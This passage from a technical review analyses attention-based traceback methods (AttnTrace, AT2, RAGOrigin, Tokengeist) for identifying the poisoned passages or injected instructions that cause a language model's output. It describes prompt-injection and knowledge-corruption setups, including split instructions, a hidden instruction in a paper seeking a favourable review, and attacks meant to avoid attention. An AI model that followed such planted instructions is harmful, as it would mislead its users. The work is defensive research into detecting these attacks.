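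The number of competing passages can't explain why averaged attention does better on some of these datasets than on others. NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO all have five malicious passages among 50, yet Llama's precision ranges from 0.75 on HotpotQA to 0.87 on NQ. On average, 1.25 of the five reported passages are clean on HotpotQA, compared with 0.65 on NQ. Perhaps the clean passages on HotpotQA receive more attention, or the malicious ones receive less. The pattern may also depend on the model, since Qwen's precision varies only from 0.79 to 0.83 across the same three datasets.

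AT2 is a more useful comparison because, on the prompt-injection datasets, it reads attention from the same model on the same contexts. It gives each head a learned weight, and its precision is 0.10 to 0.14 higher than that of averaged attention. Five rival texts therefore don't prevent a good ranking if the method uses the right heads. This fits the two-head example, in which an investigator who ignored the second head would always rank the malicious texts first. It also fits the simpler explanation that uninformative heads add noise whether or not there are rivals.

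Wang and colleagues don't separate the effects of dispersion on AT2 from those of badly chosen heads. They describe both as possible reasons for AT2's weaker performance when discussing related work, but as the actual reasons when discussing their results, with no further experiment to support the stronger claim.

With Qwen, averaged attention has a precision of only 0.57 to 0.68 on prompt injection, compared with 0.93 or 0.94 for AttnTrace. Plain averaging therefore loses much of the signal there. The long documents contain both competing texts and a lot of irrelevant text, so this result doesn't show which causes the loss.

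Averaged attention also did well in an independent test by Tang and colleagues, who measured how well several methods recover the earlier turns that a claim in a conversation depends on. Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked a sample. With Llama-3.1-8B on one of the two datasets, averaged attention had an F1 score of 39.5 per cent for the links between turns, compared with 27.2 for AttnTrace. AttnTrace found more of the original sources, 51.9 per cent compared with 34.6. The test is weak evidence about dispersion because these conversations don't have five planted texts competing to produce one output. The results do suggest that the ranking of methods depends a lot on the task.

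### The missing experiment

The claim that dispersion lowers the precision of averaged attention requires that adding malicious texts reduces the attention to each one, and that this reduction lets clean texts rank above them. Wang and colleagues measured the first effect at a fixed context length. They did not plot the precision of averaged attention against the number of malicious texts, so the second effect is an inference.

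Several results come close to answering this question. One plot shows precision rising and recall falling as the number of malicious texts grows, but it is for AttnTrace, and the limit of five reported texts explains much of the pattern. Another result includes AttnTrace without random subsets, for three and five injections, but this version still averages only the top tokens. A third compares the scores of poisoned and clean texts under averaged attention, with ten poisoned texts per question. The poisoned texts stand out less than they do under AttnTrace, but there is no matching result for a single poisoned text.

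Other researchers have varied the number of poisoned texts when testing their own methods. *Who Taught the Lie?* tests RAGOrigin with 5 to 50 per question. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) retrieves five documents each time and varies how many are poisoned. Detection gets worse when fewer are, partly because the attack is weaker and partly because the method relies on an answer recurring in several documents. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, do measure attention per document, and find that the poisoned ones receive more when two of five are poisoned. They keep that number fixed, so their result shows that adding a second poisoned document does not necessarily move clean documents to the top, but not what happens when a poisoned document competes with four or nine others.

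A direct test could start with 50 passages, one of them malicious, and replace clean passages with malicious ones of the same length until ten are malicious. A better measure than precision would be how often the original malicious passage, kept in one place, outranks each of the 40 clean passages that are never replaced. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on this measure throughout. Precision would be misleading because it would rise even for random guessing as malicious passages became more common.

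The test would also have to keep the strength of the attack from affecting the result. It could use only questions for which the first malicious passage is enough to produce the false answer, and feed the model exactly the same answer each time. Otherwise a change in the ranking might come from a change in the model's answer.

If the original passage drops in rank as competing texts are added, the attention weights of individual heads would help show why. If each head still ranks the texts in the same order but the ranking by average weight changes, the two-head explanation is right. If the order changes within heads, the added texts must have altered the logits. If the passage keeps its rank against nine competing texts, dispersion isn't what causes the misses, and averaging over tokens and heads probably loses the signal even without competition.

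Averaged attention takes about 0.8 seconds per answer with 50 passages, so running this experiment on 100 questions at ten levels of poisoning would take less than 15 minutes on one processor of the kind Wang and colleagues used.

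## Does removing rival texts restore the signal?

If rival texts draw attention away from one another, removing some of them should raise the scores of the rest. An investigator can't just delete the rivals, because finding them is the task. AttnTrace therefore removes texts at random many times and averages the scores, a method Wang and colleagues call context subsampling.

### Scoring random subsets

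AttnTrace keeps a random 40 per cent of the texts and drops the others. The model then processes the instruction, the remaining texts and the original output in a single pass. The output stays the same even if the remaining texts would never have produced it. Each remaining text gets the average attention of its five most attended tokens, and each dropped text gets zero. AttnTrace repeats this with 30 subsets and averages the results:

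$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[t \in S_b]\;\text{score}_K(t, S_b)$$

Here B is the number of subsets, S_b is the b-th subset, and score_K is the top-K average within that subset. The factor before score_K is 1 if S_b contains text t and 0 otherwise.

With 50 retrieved passages, each subset contains 20. Suppose five of the 50 are malicious. When one of them is in a subset, 19 of the other 49 passages are there too, so it meets 4 × 19/49 rivals on average, or about 1.6 instead of 4. It meets none only if all four rivals are among the 30 passages left out, which has a probability of

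$$\frac{30 \times 29 \times 28 \times 27}{49 \times 48 \times 47 \times 46} \approx 0.13$$

With ten malicious passages, a subset that includes one of them also includes about 3.5 rivals on average. Only 0.7 per cent of such subsets include no rivals. Subsampling therefore reduces the competition but rarely eliminates it.

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the method. Take the m tokens in the context that could each lead the model to the output, and let Δ be the gap between the highest and lowest of their logits. The largest attention weight that any of them can have is then limited by

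$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

If the m logits are equal, the limit is 1/m, so going from five such tokens to two raises it from 0.2 to 0.5. Wang and colleagues argue that malicious texts with the same goal contain tokens with similar key vectors, which keeps Δ small. But the limit rises quickly as the logits spread out, reaching 0.83 with five tokens and a Δ of 3. It also doesn't cover clean texts, and attention to them also rises when other texts are removed from the context.

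### An uneven number of draws

The published formula divides every score by 30, although a text appears in an average of only 12 of the 30 subsets, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. A text that appears in 15 subsets therefore gets a score 25 per cent higher than one that appears in 12, even if the model attends to both equally.

This noise matters when scores are close. Suppose a clean text gets 80 per cent as much attention as a malicious one whenever it appears. It would outrank the malicious text about a quarter of the time because it happened to appear more often. If it got half as much attention, this would happen about 2 per cent of the time. Dividing each score by the number of times the text appeared would remove the problem. The code is public, so a user could easily make that change if the code follows the published formula.

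Subsampling has another drawback: when there is only one malicious text, 60 per cent of the subsets don't contain it. The false answer is still in the prompt, and the attention that the malicious text would have received goes elsewhere, so clean texts can get far more attention than they would in the full context.

Suppose that in the full context a lone malicious text gets 0.60 of the attention in a single head, one clean text gets 0.20, and the other 48 texts share the rest equally. If the logits stay fixed, the malicious text averages 0.81 over the subsets that contain it and the clean text averages 0.53 over the subsets that contain it, so the ratio between them falls from 3 to about 1.5. The clean text would rank first in about 15 per cent of runs with the published divisor, but in well under 1 per cent with a divisor equal to each text's number of appearances.

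In practice, the method has worked well when the context contains a single malicious text. Wang and colleagues placed one after ten clean passages and traced the answers using attention from one layer of the model. AttnTrace ranked the malicious text first after every successful attack, including attacks designed to keep attention away from it. They also tested an 18,350-word research paper from the internet with a hidden instruction to review it positively. GPT-4o-mini recommended acceptance, and AttnTrace gave its highest score to the segment containing the instruction. A single malicious text may usually score far enough above the clean ones to stay first despite the added noise.

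### Fewer rivals or a shorter context

Subsampling reduces the number of rivals and shortens the context, and these changes can affect the ranking differently, as the two-head example from the previous section shows. Suppose its 1,000 tokens form 50 texts of 20 tokens each, and five of the texts are malicious. The first head responds to a key token in each malicious text, and the second responds to a sink token in one clean text. The table shows each token's attention, averaged over the two heads, if the logits stay fixed.

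| Context | Malicious text's key token | Clean text's sink token |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| Fewer rivals, still 1,000 tokens | 0.103 | 0.075 |
| All five malicious texts, only 400 tokens | 0.084 | 0.153 |
| Fewer rivals and 400 tokens (subsampling) | 0.153 | 0.153 |

Removing rivals alone would rank the malicious text first, but shortening the context helps the clean text more than the malicious one. The five malicious texts already take two thirds of the first head's attention, so they gain little when ordinary text is removed, while the sink token's share of the second head's attention doubles. The combined result is a near tie. If the sink token kept 0.15 of its head's attention at any context length, its average across the two heads would stay at 0.075, and subsampling would put the malicious text well ahead.

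Averaging may also help by itself, even when no text has a rival. The attention a text receives depends partly on its position and on the texts around it, which vary from subset to subset. Averaging over 30 prompts could reduce the effect of this variation.

No published experiment separates the effect of removing rivals from the effect of shortening the context. Wang and colleagues kept the context length fixed when they measured how rivals reduce attention, but they did not subsample or rank the texts in that experiment. One useful test would be to replace the dropped texts with unrelated text of the same length, which would remove rivals without shortening the context. Another would be to drop only clean texts, which would shorten the context but leave all the rivals in place.

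### Choosing the size and number of subsets

The best evidence that subsampling works comes from tests that vary the share of texts in each subset. Wang and colleagues ran such tests on MuSiQue and NarrativeQA, with the malicious instruction inserted three or five times per document. As the share increased, precision and recall rose, levelled off and then fell. A share of 100 per cent means no subsampling, so the fall at the end shows that subsampling improves on top-K averaging alone.

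The arithmetic for 50 texts, five of them malicious, and 30 subsets gives a plausible reason for this shape.

| Share of texts kept | Rivals a malicious text meets, on average | Its subsets with no rival | Appearances, on average | Standard deviation of appearances, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 70% | 3 | 55% |
| 20% | 0.7 | 43% | 6 | 37% |
| 40% | 1.6 | 13% | 12 | 22% |
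| 60% | 2.4 | 2% | 18 | 15% |
| 80% | 3.2 | 0.1% | 24 | 9% |
| 100% | 4.0 | 0% | 30 | 0% |

Small subsets reduce competition the most, but with only 30 of them the scores are noisy. If each subset holds 10 per cent of the texts, a text has a 4 per cent chance of appearing in none of them, which would leave it with a score of zero. Large subsets give steadier scores but leave most of the rivals in place, so the default of 40 per cent is a compromise.

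If noise makes small subsets worse, using more of them should help. Wang and colleagues found that precision and recall rise with the number of subsets and then level off, but they varied the number and the size separately. A test with several hundred small subsets would show whether removing nearly all the rival texts improves the ranking further.

The same experiments could also help identify the cause. If competition is the main problem, leaving out subsampling should do more harm with five injections than with three. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern for both but don't compare the size of the decline, so competition and length both remain possible explanations.

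### Time and memory

Thirty subsets, each with 40 per cent of the texts, contain 12 times as many context tokens as the full context. Running time increased by a similar factor in Wang and colleagues' main comparison, where AttnTrace took 6 to 44 seconds per answer, 8 to 13 times as long as plain averaging.

This is fast enough for investigating an attack afterwards, but too slow for checking an agent's actions in real time, which Wang and colleagues say should take no more than a few seconds. Each subset takes about a second or less, and none depends on another, so an operator with enough processors could run them all at once.

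Subsampling saves memory because the model never processes the full context. For a context of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B needed 39.9 gigabytes with subsampling and 74.8 with plain averaging, a reduction of 47 per cent. The model's parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, whatever the length of the context, so only the remaining 59 gigabytes shrink, by about 60 per cent.

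### Texts that work only together

Random removal could cause problems when an output depends on several texts at once. In one attack that Wang and colleagues tested, one text attributes a false claim to a particular source and another tells the model to prefer that source. Neither is enough by itself. Random subsampling removes a text's partner as often as it removes any given rival. With 50 texts and subsets of 20, the partner is missing from 61 per cent of the subsets that contain the text.

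AttnTrace nevertheless did about as well as TracLLM, which scores combinations of texts by their effect on the output, and ran roughly 17 times as fast.

| Attack by a pair of texts | Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | TracLLM | 0.43 | 0.98 | 389 |
| Prompt injection | AttnTrace | 0.42 | 0.98 | 21 |
| Knowledge corruption | TracLLM | 0.37 | 0.91 | 150 |
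| Knowledge corruption | AttnTrace | 0.40 | 0.99 | 9 |

(Precision is low because each method reports five texts and only about two are malicious.)

Wang and colleagues explain the result by saying that every output token draws on all the earlier tokens, so attention captures the joint influence of several texts. This explanation can only apply to the subsets that contain both texts, which are a minority. For knowledge corruption, at least, a simpler reason may be that both malicious texts repeat the user's question word for word, which could attract attention to each text whether or not the other is present.

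In a harder test, Wang and colleagues split an instruction into four pieces and put each at a random place in a long document. GPT-4o-mini produced the outputs. Because current models mostly resist this attack, the researchers left out the user's instruction. They compared AttnTrace with RAGOrigin, the traceback method from *Who Taught the Lie?*, and RAGForensics, an earlier method that also traces poisoned passages in retrieval systems. The table gives precision and recall with five reported texts.

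| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.85 | 16–27 |
| RAGOrigin | 0.33 / 0.37 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.37 | 9–13 |
| RAGForensics | 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.11 / 0.13 | 324–485 |

When AttnTrace reported ten texts instead of five, its recall rose to between 0.88 and 0.98, but its precision fell to about 0.45.

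Wang and colleagues say RAGOrigin and RAGForensics get weak results because both score each text separately. A piece of an instruction has little effect by itself, so it gets a low score. But AttnTrace rarely scores the four pieces together either. A MuSiQue document contains about 112 texts of 100 words, and a subset with 40 per cent of them includes all four pieces only about 2 per cent of the time. In most runs of 30 subsets, at most one subset would include all four.

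AttnTrace must therefore be finding most of the pieces in subsets that could not have produced the output. One likely reason it can do this is that the finished output is always in the prompt, and at least one piece contains words from it. The other pieces are instructions in the middle of a document about something else, which may be enough to draw attention. Finding the pieces this way is useful for detecting an attack, but it is poor evidence that attention measures how they worked together.

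On ordinary attacks, where each malicious text is enough by itself, RAGOrigin is a better choice than AttnTrace because it is at least as accurate and takes about half as long on most datasets. RAGForensics is also accurate on knowledge corruption, with a precision of 0.90 to 0.99, but its precision is only 0.47 to 0.60 on prompt injection, and it takes several minutes on long documents.

RAGOrigin's success shows that a method can do very well on these attacks by scoring each text separately. Single-text contribution also scores each text separately, but it did worse than AttnTrace on all three knowledge-corruption datasets, perhaps because a clean passage on the right topic can also make the false answer more probable.

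### Repeated information in agent conversations

Tang and colleagues also tested AttnTrace without planted texts, on conversations between users and AI agents that call tools. Information often appears more than once in these conversations. For example, an agent might look up a booking, tell the user the price, and use the price again several turns later. The original result and the agent's restatement then contain the same fact, and both could attract attention.

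The test covers 3,970 claims from 685 conversations in two sets. ConFETTI includes tasks such as booking hotels and making medical appointments, and TauBench consists of customer service for airlines and shops. Each claim has a reference graph that links it to the turns it depends on, and links those turns to earlier ones, back to the original sources. Three of the researchers checked 100 model-generated graphs from an early version and judged that 95 per cent were correct or had only minor problems.

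The table shows percentages averaged over four open models. The F1 score for links combines precision and recall. Source recall is the share of the original sources that a method finds.

| Method | ConFETTI, F1 for links | ConFETTI, source recall | TauBench, F1 for links | TauBench, source recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 38.4 | 33.7 | 18.8 | 15.4 |
| AT2 | 40.2 | 39.1 | 18.1 | 19.9 |
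| AttnTrace | 24.5 | 46.8 | 11.8 | 28.1 |
| Averaged attention, turn by turn | 70.3 | 91.9 | 52.5 | 86.9 |
| AT2, turn by turn | 72.4 | 92.5 | 54.5 | 86.2 |
| AttnTrace, turn by turn | 42.5 | 86.6 | 20.8 | 64.8 |

In a single pass, AttnTrace finds more of the original sources than averaged attention or AT2 does, but it is worse at finding the links. Subsampling could account for both results. When a subset drops the agent's restatement and keeps the original, the original can get the attention that the restatement would have received, which is how subsampling should work for rival texts. But the reference graph links the claim directly to the restatement, so a method that ranks the original above the restatement scores lower on links.

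AttnTrace may find more sources simply because it selects more turns. Tang and colleagues keep up to three turns at each step, provided that their scores are close enough to the highest. Subsampling can bring scores closer together, as in the example with a lone malicious text, so more turns would pass this test. AttnTrace would then also report more false links. The comparison with averaged attention doesn't isolate the effect of subsampling either, because that baseline adds up the attention to all the tokens in a sentence, while AttnTrace averages the top five.

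The results also show signs of noise. On a small set of ConFETTI claims, AttnTrace's F1 score for links rose from 37.0 to 42.1 per cent when it followed two turns at each step instead of one, while averaged attention and AT2 gained only about one point. Tang and colleagues conclude that AttnTrace's top-scoring turn is less reliably the right one. Its overall results were stable, with a standard deviation between runs of no more than 0.7 points for links on ConFETTI, but that figure is for an average over 493 claims. An investigator usually wants to trace a single claim, for which the standard deviation could be as high as about 16 points if the errors are independent.

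In a test on 60 TauBench claims, scoring single words instead of sentences raised the source recall of AttnTrace's turn-by-turn version by 28 points. Tang and colleagues suggest that smaller pieces of text give finer control over what each subset leaves out. However, the number of subsets grew with the number of pieces, so part of the gain may come from averaging over more subsets. Scoring single words also made the method too slow for routine use.

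The turn-by-turn rows in the table show Tang and colleagues' own method, Tokengeist, which removes competing copies more systematically. It first finds the turns that a claim seems to depend on. If one of them came from the agent, Tokengeist treats that turn as a new output and traces it using only the turns before it. It doesn't use attention to connect a tool result to the request that produced it, and it stops when it reaches a message from the user or the system. When it traces the agent's restatement of a price, for example, the restatement is no longer part of the context, so it can't compete with the original.

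With averaged attention, this raised source recall from 34 to 92 per cent on ConFETTI and from 15 to 87 per cent on TauBench. Most of the improvement on TauBench came from tracing the agent's turns, since connecting tool results to requests added less than one point by itself.

How many sources a single pass misses depends on both their distance from the claim and the number of links between them and the claim. On ConFETTI, averaged attention found 65 per cent of directly linked sources within four turns of a claim, but only 30 per cent of equally close sources that were two or three links away. It found 32 per cent of directly linked sources that were at least ten turns away.

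Tokengeist's gains don't depend on attention. With a simple measure of similarity in meaning, working turn by turn raised source recall on ConFETTI from 58.5 to 80.7 per cent. In a single pass, that measure found more of the original sources than any of the attention methods, but it was worse than averaged attention at finding the links between turns.

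## Does concentrated attention mean better attribution?

Top-K averaging and subsampling both favour concentrated attention, but more concentration does not always improve traceback. Attention can concentrate on the wrong text, and when many texts contributed to an output, an accurate method should spread its scores over all of them.

### Measuring concentration

Attention can be concentrated within a text, when a few of its tokens receive most of the attention to that text, or across texts, when a few texts receive most of the attention to the context. One can occur without the other. In the earlier example with two texts of 100 tokens, five tokens received 84 per cent of the attention to the malicious text, while attention to the clean text was spread evenly over its tokens. But the two texts received almost the same total, so attention across them was about as dispersed as it could be.

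When several malicious texts compete, the concern is dispersion across texts. Each text has a share p of the total score. The simplest measures of dispersion are the largest share and the top-K share, which is the sum of the K largest. The entropy H, computed here from the shares p instead of single attention weights, takes every share into account. Its exponential, e^H, gives an effective number of texts, which is n when n texts have equal shares.

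| Measure | Ten texts with equal shares | One text with 0.9, nine sharing 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Share of the top three | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Entropy | 2.30 | 0.54 |
| Effective number of texts | 10 | 1.7 |

Averaging attention over heads can hide concentration in individual heads, but that concentration isn't always informative. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026), which studies how to adapt a model's computation to long contexts, finds that some heads have near-zero entropy for every query, while others have an entropy that varies by query. A head that always attends to a sink token or to the previous token would have near-zero entropy but reveal little about what caused a particular output.

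### When dispersion is accurate

*DioR* (2025), which concerns systems that retrieve documents while a model is generating an answer, uses the entropy of attribution scores as a sign of hallucination (false or unsupported output). It treats a uniform distribution as hallucination and a concentrated one as its absence. This is reasonable for a question that one passage answers. But if an answer lists ten facts, each from a different passage, an accurate method would give the ten passages similar scores and therefore produce high entropy.

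If ten malicious texts are interchangeable, attention scores that give each a tenth of the credit reflect their contributions fairly, as Shapley values would. These low scores are a problem only if clean texts score higher by chance or for unrelated reasons.

Suppose the malicious texts split 0.30 of the attention equally, and a few clean texts get 0.04 each. Five malicious texts would get 0.06 each and rank above every clean text. Ten would get 0.03 each and rank below those few clean texts. If no clean text got more than 0.01, even twenty malicious texts with 0.015 each would rank above every clean text.

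What matters is the gap between malicious and clean scores, compared with how much the scores vary. If the scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, the probability that a malicious text outranks a clean one is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_m - \mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_c^2}}\right)$$

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, m stands for malicious and c for clean, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 0.02 between the means and standard deviations of 0.01, the probability is 0.92. If thinner attention halves every score, the gap and standard deviations both halve, and the probability stays at 0.92. If it halves the gap but doesn't change the standard deviations, the probability falls to 0.76.

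Entropy doesn't measure this gap, because it depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which texts have them. In the following invented cases, a context has 50 texts, five of them malicious, and a method reports the five with the highest scores.

| How attention is divided | Effective number of texts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious texts 0.06 each, clean texts share 0.70 equally | 43 | 1.0 |
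| One clean text 0.90, malicious texts 0.01 each, other clean texts share 0.05 equally | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Five clean texts 0.18 each, all other texts share 0.10 equally | 8.6 | 0 |

Precision is perfect even in the case where attention is most dispersed, because each malicious text still gets almost four times as much attention as a clean one. Wang and colleagues' comparison of the scores of malicious and clean texts is therefore better evidence for AttnTrace than a measure of concentration would be.

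### Choosing heads by the gap

Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, compared two ways of choosing attention heads, one based on the amount of attention to the right document and the other on the gap. Their task was to reorder search results by how much attention the words of a query pay to each document. An existing method, QR, selects the heads that give the most attention to the relevant document. Their own method, CoRe, selects heads that give the relevant document more attention than they give its competitors. If s is the attention that head h gives to a document, d⁺ is the relevant document and D⁻ is the set of irrelevant ones, the head's CoRe score is

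$$S(h) = \frac{e^{s(d^+)/t}}{e^{s(d^+)/t} + \sum_{d \in D^-} e^{s(d)/t}}$$

The constant t controls how strongly the CoRe score responds to differences in attention. Suppose head A gives 0.40 to the relevant document and 0.45 to a similar but irrelevant one, while head B gives them 0.10 and 0.01. QR would rank A higher. With t = 0.1, the value used for two of the models, A has a CoRe score of 0.38 and B has 0.71, so CoRe would rank B higher. Tran and colleagues prove that such differences in ranking are always possible.

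They chose eight heads per model, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, using 1,000 questions from NQ. Each question came with one relevant passage and 49 irrelevant ones that a search system had ranked highly. They then tested the heads on 15 datasets. The table gives results for Quora, where the task is to find duplicates of a question among many similar questions. The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results.

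| Model | All heads | Most attention to the relevant document (QR) | Largest gap (CoRe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81.1 | 71.5 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 81.2 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 83.1 | 79.8 | 80.1 |

In every model, the heads that gave the relevant document the most attention did worse than all heads together, presumably because they also attended strongly to near-duplicates. Choosing heads by the gap did better than QR in every model, but with Granite it still did worse than using all the heads. Averaged over the 15 datasets, its advantage over QR was smaller (0.8 to 3.8 points).

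This is good evidence that a head's attention to the right text is useful only if the head attends less to similar wrong texts. The method would need some care in traceback, because an investigator wants to find all the malicious texts, even when they compete with one another. If the selection procedure counted one malicious text as relevant and the others as irrelevant, it would reject heads that responded to all of them.

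### Making attention sparser

If concentration made attention easier to interpret, models trained to concentrate should give better explanations. Some evidence supports this. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) reports that a model can generally retain 95 per cent of its performance with 1 per cent of its attention scores. Across types of task, the number of scores needed rises with attention entropy (correlation 0.847), so low entropy indicates that a model can do without most of its context tokens. However, this relationship follows partly from how attention works, because discarding near-zero weights barely changes a head's output. It also doesn't show which of the remaining tokens caused a given answer.

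*The Explanation Game* (2020) uses text classifiers with sparse attention (sparsemax or a form of entmax) and takes the words with non-zero weights as the explanation. It argues that this explanation is more likely to be faithful because the mechanism that selects the words also influences the decision. A word with zero weight contributes nothing through its own vector at that layer, although earlier layers may have mixed information about it into other words' vectors.

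Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested how much this mixing matters in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021). They trained BiLSTMs and small Transformers to classify film reviews and newsgroup posts, using either ordinary softmax attention or sparse attention. They used gradients to measure how much each input word influenced each vector that the attention layer could select. The normalised entropy of this influence, which is 1 when every word has equal influence, averaged 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax. Sparse attention selected fewer vectors, but each one still depended on many words.

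On film reviews, attention also agreed less with gradients and deletion as the researchers made it sparser. They suggest that a model trained to attend to fewer vectors may compensate by storing information from more words in each. They conclude that sparse attention did not improve explanations in their tests and may have made them worse. They also note that *The Explanation Game* found a benefit from sparsity with a different measure.

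One of their claims doesn't match their reported numbers. They say that influence on the prediction spread over more words as attention became sparser, and cite correlations of −0.41 to −0.94 between their sparsity setting and the entropy of that influence. They define a higher setting as sparser attention, so a negative correlation would mean that influence became more concentrated. The error could be in the sign or the interpretation. It doesn't affect the other result, that sparser attention agreed less with the measures of influence.

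More recent work has had better results with language models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing model further, with a penalty on the number of attention links and a limit on how much the model's predictions may worsen. The retrained model uses far fewer heads and links for a task, so its computation is easier for a person to follow. But its attention is more concentrated because training made the computation itself more concentrated. This doesn't imply that an ordinary model's attention would be more accurate if a scoring rule made it look sharper. An investigator also has to explain the original model's output, and the retrained model might have relied on different texts.

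### Sharp attention on the wrong words

*ReFilter* (Chen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which concentrated attention was misleading. A model used retrieved passages in its prompt to answer a question whose correct answer was "Iraq". A few tokens received extremely high attention and most received almost none, but the highly attended tokens were often words other than "Iraq". If many of them were sinks, a top-K average might still have ranked the right passage first, since sinks can carry information about the surrounding text.

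Chen and colleagues compare this attention with the weights in their own system, ReFilter, which encodes the retrieved passages separately instead of putting them in the prompt. ReFilter gives each token a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the token and the question, and multiplies the score by a learned weight for the token's position. It then adds the weighted token vectors to the model's internal state. In the example, ReFilter's weights were smoother than attention and consistently high on "Iraq".

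Chen and colleagues describe this as more faithful attribution, but they only check whether high weights fall on the answer word, which makes an attribution plausible but not necessarily faithful. To show that it was faithful, they would have had to remove tokens or change their weights and measure the effect on the answer. They also compare only one example, and the two sets of weights come from different systems, which may have reached the answer in different ways.

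Still, ReFilter's weights don't have to sum to 1, so one passage can get a high weight without lowering the weight of a rival. Suppose five identical passages each get a weight of 0.9. ReFilter adds their vectors and then rescales the sum to a standard size, which cancels the fivefold increase. Each passage therefore accounts for only a fifth of what the model receives, even though its weight is 0.9. These weights would help an investigator find all five passages, but they would overstate how much each one contributed. Softmax attention would show the equal division more accurately, but it would make each passage harder to find.

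AttnTrace's success against single malicious texts designed to avoid attention suggests that a text can't easily influence an output while receiving little attention. Wang and colleagues did not test such attacks with several malicious texts. Those texts could share the influence, so low attention to each would be most likely to hide them in that case.

### Correct answers that draw on more evidence

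In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the influence behind correct answers tended to be spread across many tokens. If concentration were a sign of good attribution, we might expect that influence to come from a few decisive tokens instead. They used Llama-3 8B to answer questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, which all require information from more than one passage. For each dataset, they compared 500 correct answers with 500 wrong ones, using another language model to judge correctness.

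They represented the computation behind each answer as an attribution graph, with tokens as nodes and links that measure how much one token's vectors contribute to another's. To calculate the links, they kept the attention weights fixed and replaced the part of each layer that processes tokens separately with a simpler substitute called a transcoder. They then calculated each node's PageRank, a measure designed for web pages that is high when other important nodes link to a node. Graphs of correct answers tended to have a lower maximum PageRank, so influence depended less on a single token. They also had longer paths and more links. Guo and colleagues found similar differences with Qwen-3 8B.

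The links in these graphs depend on value vectors and the transcoders as well as on attention, so influence could be spread widely even if attention was concentrated. The nodes include the question and the generated answer as well as the retrieved passages, so a low maximum doesn't necessarily mean that more passages contributed.

The study compares correct answers with wrong ones, so it doesn't test whether the attributions are accurate. If the graphs are accurate, a concentrated graph for a wrong answer correctly shows that the model relied too heavily on a few tokens. The questions required several passages, so a correct answer should usually draw on more than one. In a knowledge-corruption attack, a single passage can be enough to produce the output, so a concentrated graph might be accurate.

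Guo and colleagues also changed the attention weights directly. In the lower layers, they strengthened attention among the words of the question and weakened attention to the retrieved passages. In the higher layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the generated answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent on 667 questions with both useful and distracting passages. This shows that where a model directs its attention can affect whether its answer is correct. But the changes shifted attention between parts of the prompt, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of concentration.

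Direct comparisons of attention entropy with the correctness of answers give mixed results. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) finds that attention was more diffuse when Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B hallucinated, but that entropy did not change noticeably in the Phi and Qwen models it tested. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (More and Pawar, 2026) studies two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. In the larger model, a high maximum entropy during an answer predicted failure, while a high mean entropy predicted success.

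The two measures probably rise and fall together, which could explain their opposite directions. When correlated measures enter the same regression, one can have a negative coefficient even if each would predict failure on its own. The predictions were also weak. For the larger model, measures of output confidence gave an AUROC of 0.58, and attention raised it to 0.66.

Even a strong relationship between entropy and correctness would be hard to apply to an attack. A model that copies a planted answer is wrong, but its attention may be sharply focused on the passage that caused the error. Entropy would then be low and the attribution good, despite the wrong answer.

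### A test with known causes

The most direct test would compare entropy with the precision of averaged attention in contexts where researchers know which texts caused the output. They could vary the number of malicious texts from one to ten, as in the experiment proposed earlier. For each context, they would confirm that the false answer disappears when they remove all the malicious texts, then calculate the effective number of texts and the precision when reporting as many texts as there are malicious ones.

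The analysis should compare contexts of the same length and with the same number of malicious texts, because entropy tends to rise with both. Otherwise, entropy might seem to predict poor precision only because longer contexts are harder to search. Entropy should also be measured separately for each head, since the average can look dispersed even when individual heads are concentrated. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the entropy of each head to predict whether an answer is correct. The same approach would work for predicting the precision of traceback.

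The gap between malicious and clean scores would almost certainly predict precision better than entropy, because the gap largely determines the ranking. But an investigator can't calculate the gap without knowing which texts are malicious, whereas entropy requires only the scores. If low entropy reliably accompanied high precision, an investigator could use it to judge when to trust a ranking, even though concentration didn't make the ranking accurate.

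A variation on this test could check whether dispersion reflects the number of texts that contributed. Suppose five malicious passages all say that a war ended in 1917, but each invents a different last battle. If the model's answer gives the year and one of the battles, all five passages could have contributed to the year, but only one could have supplied the battle's name. An accurate method should give that passage most of the score for the name, and could reasonably spread the score for the year over all five.
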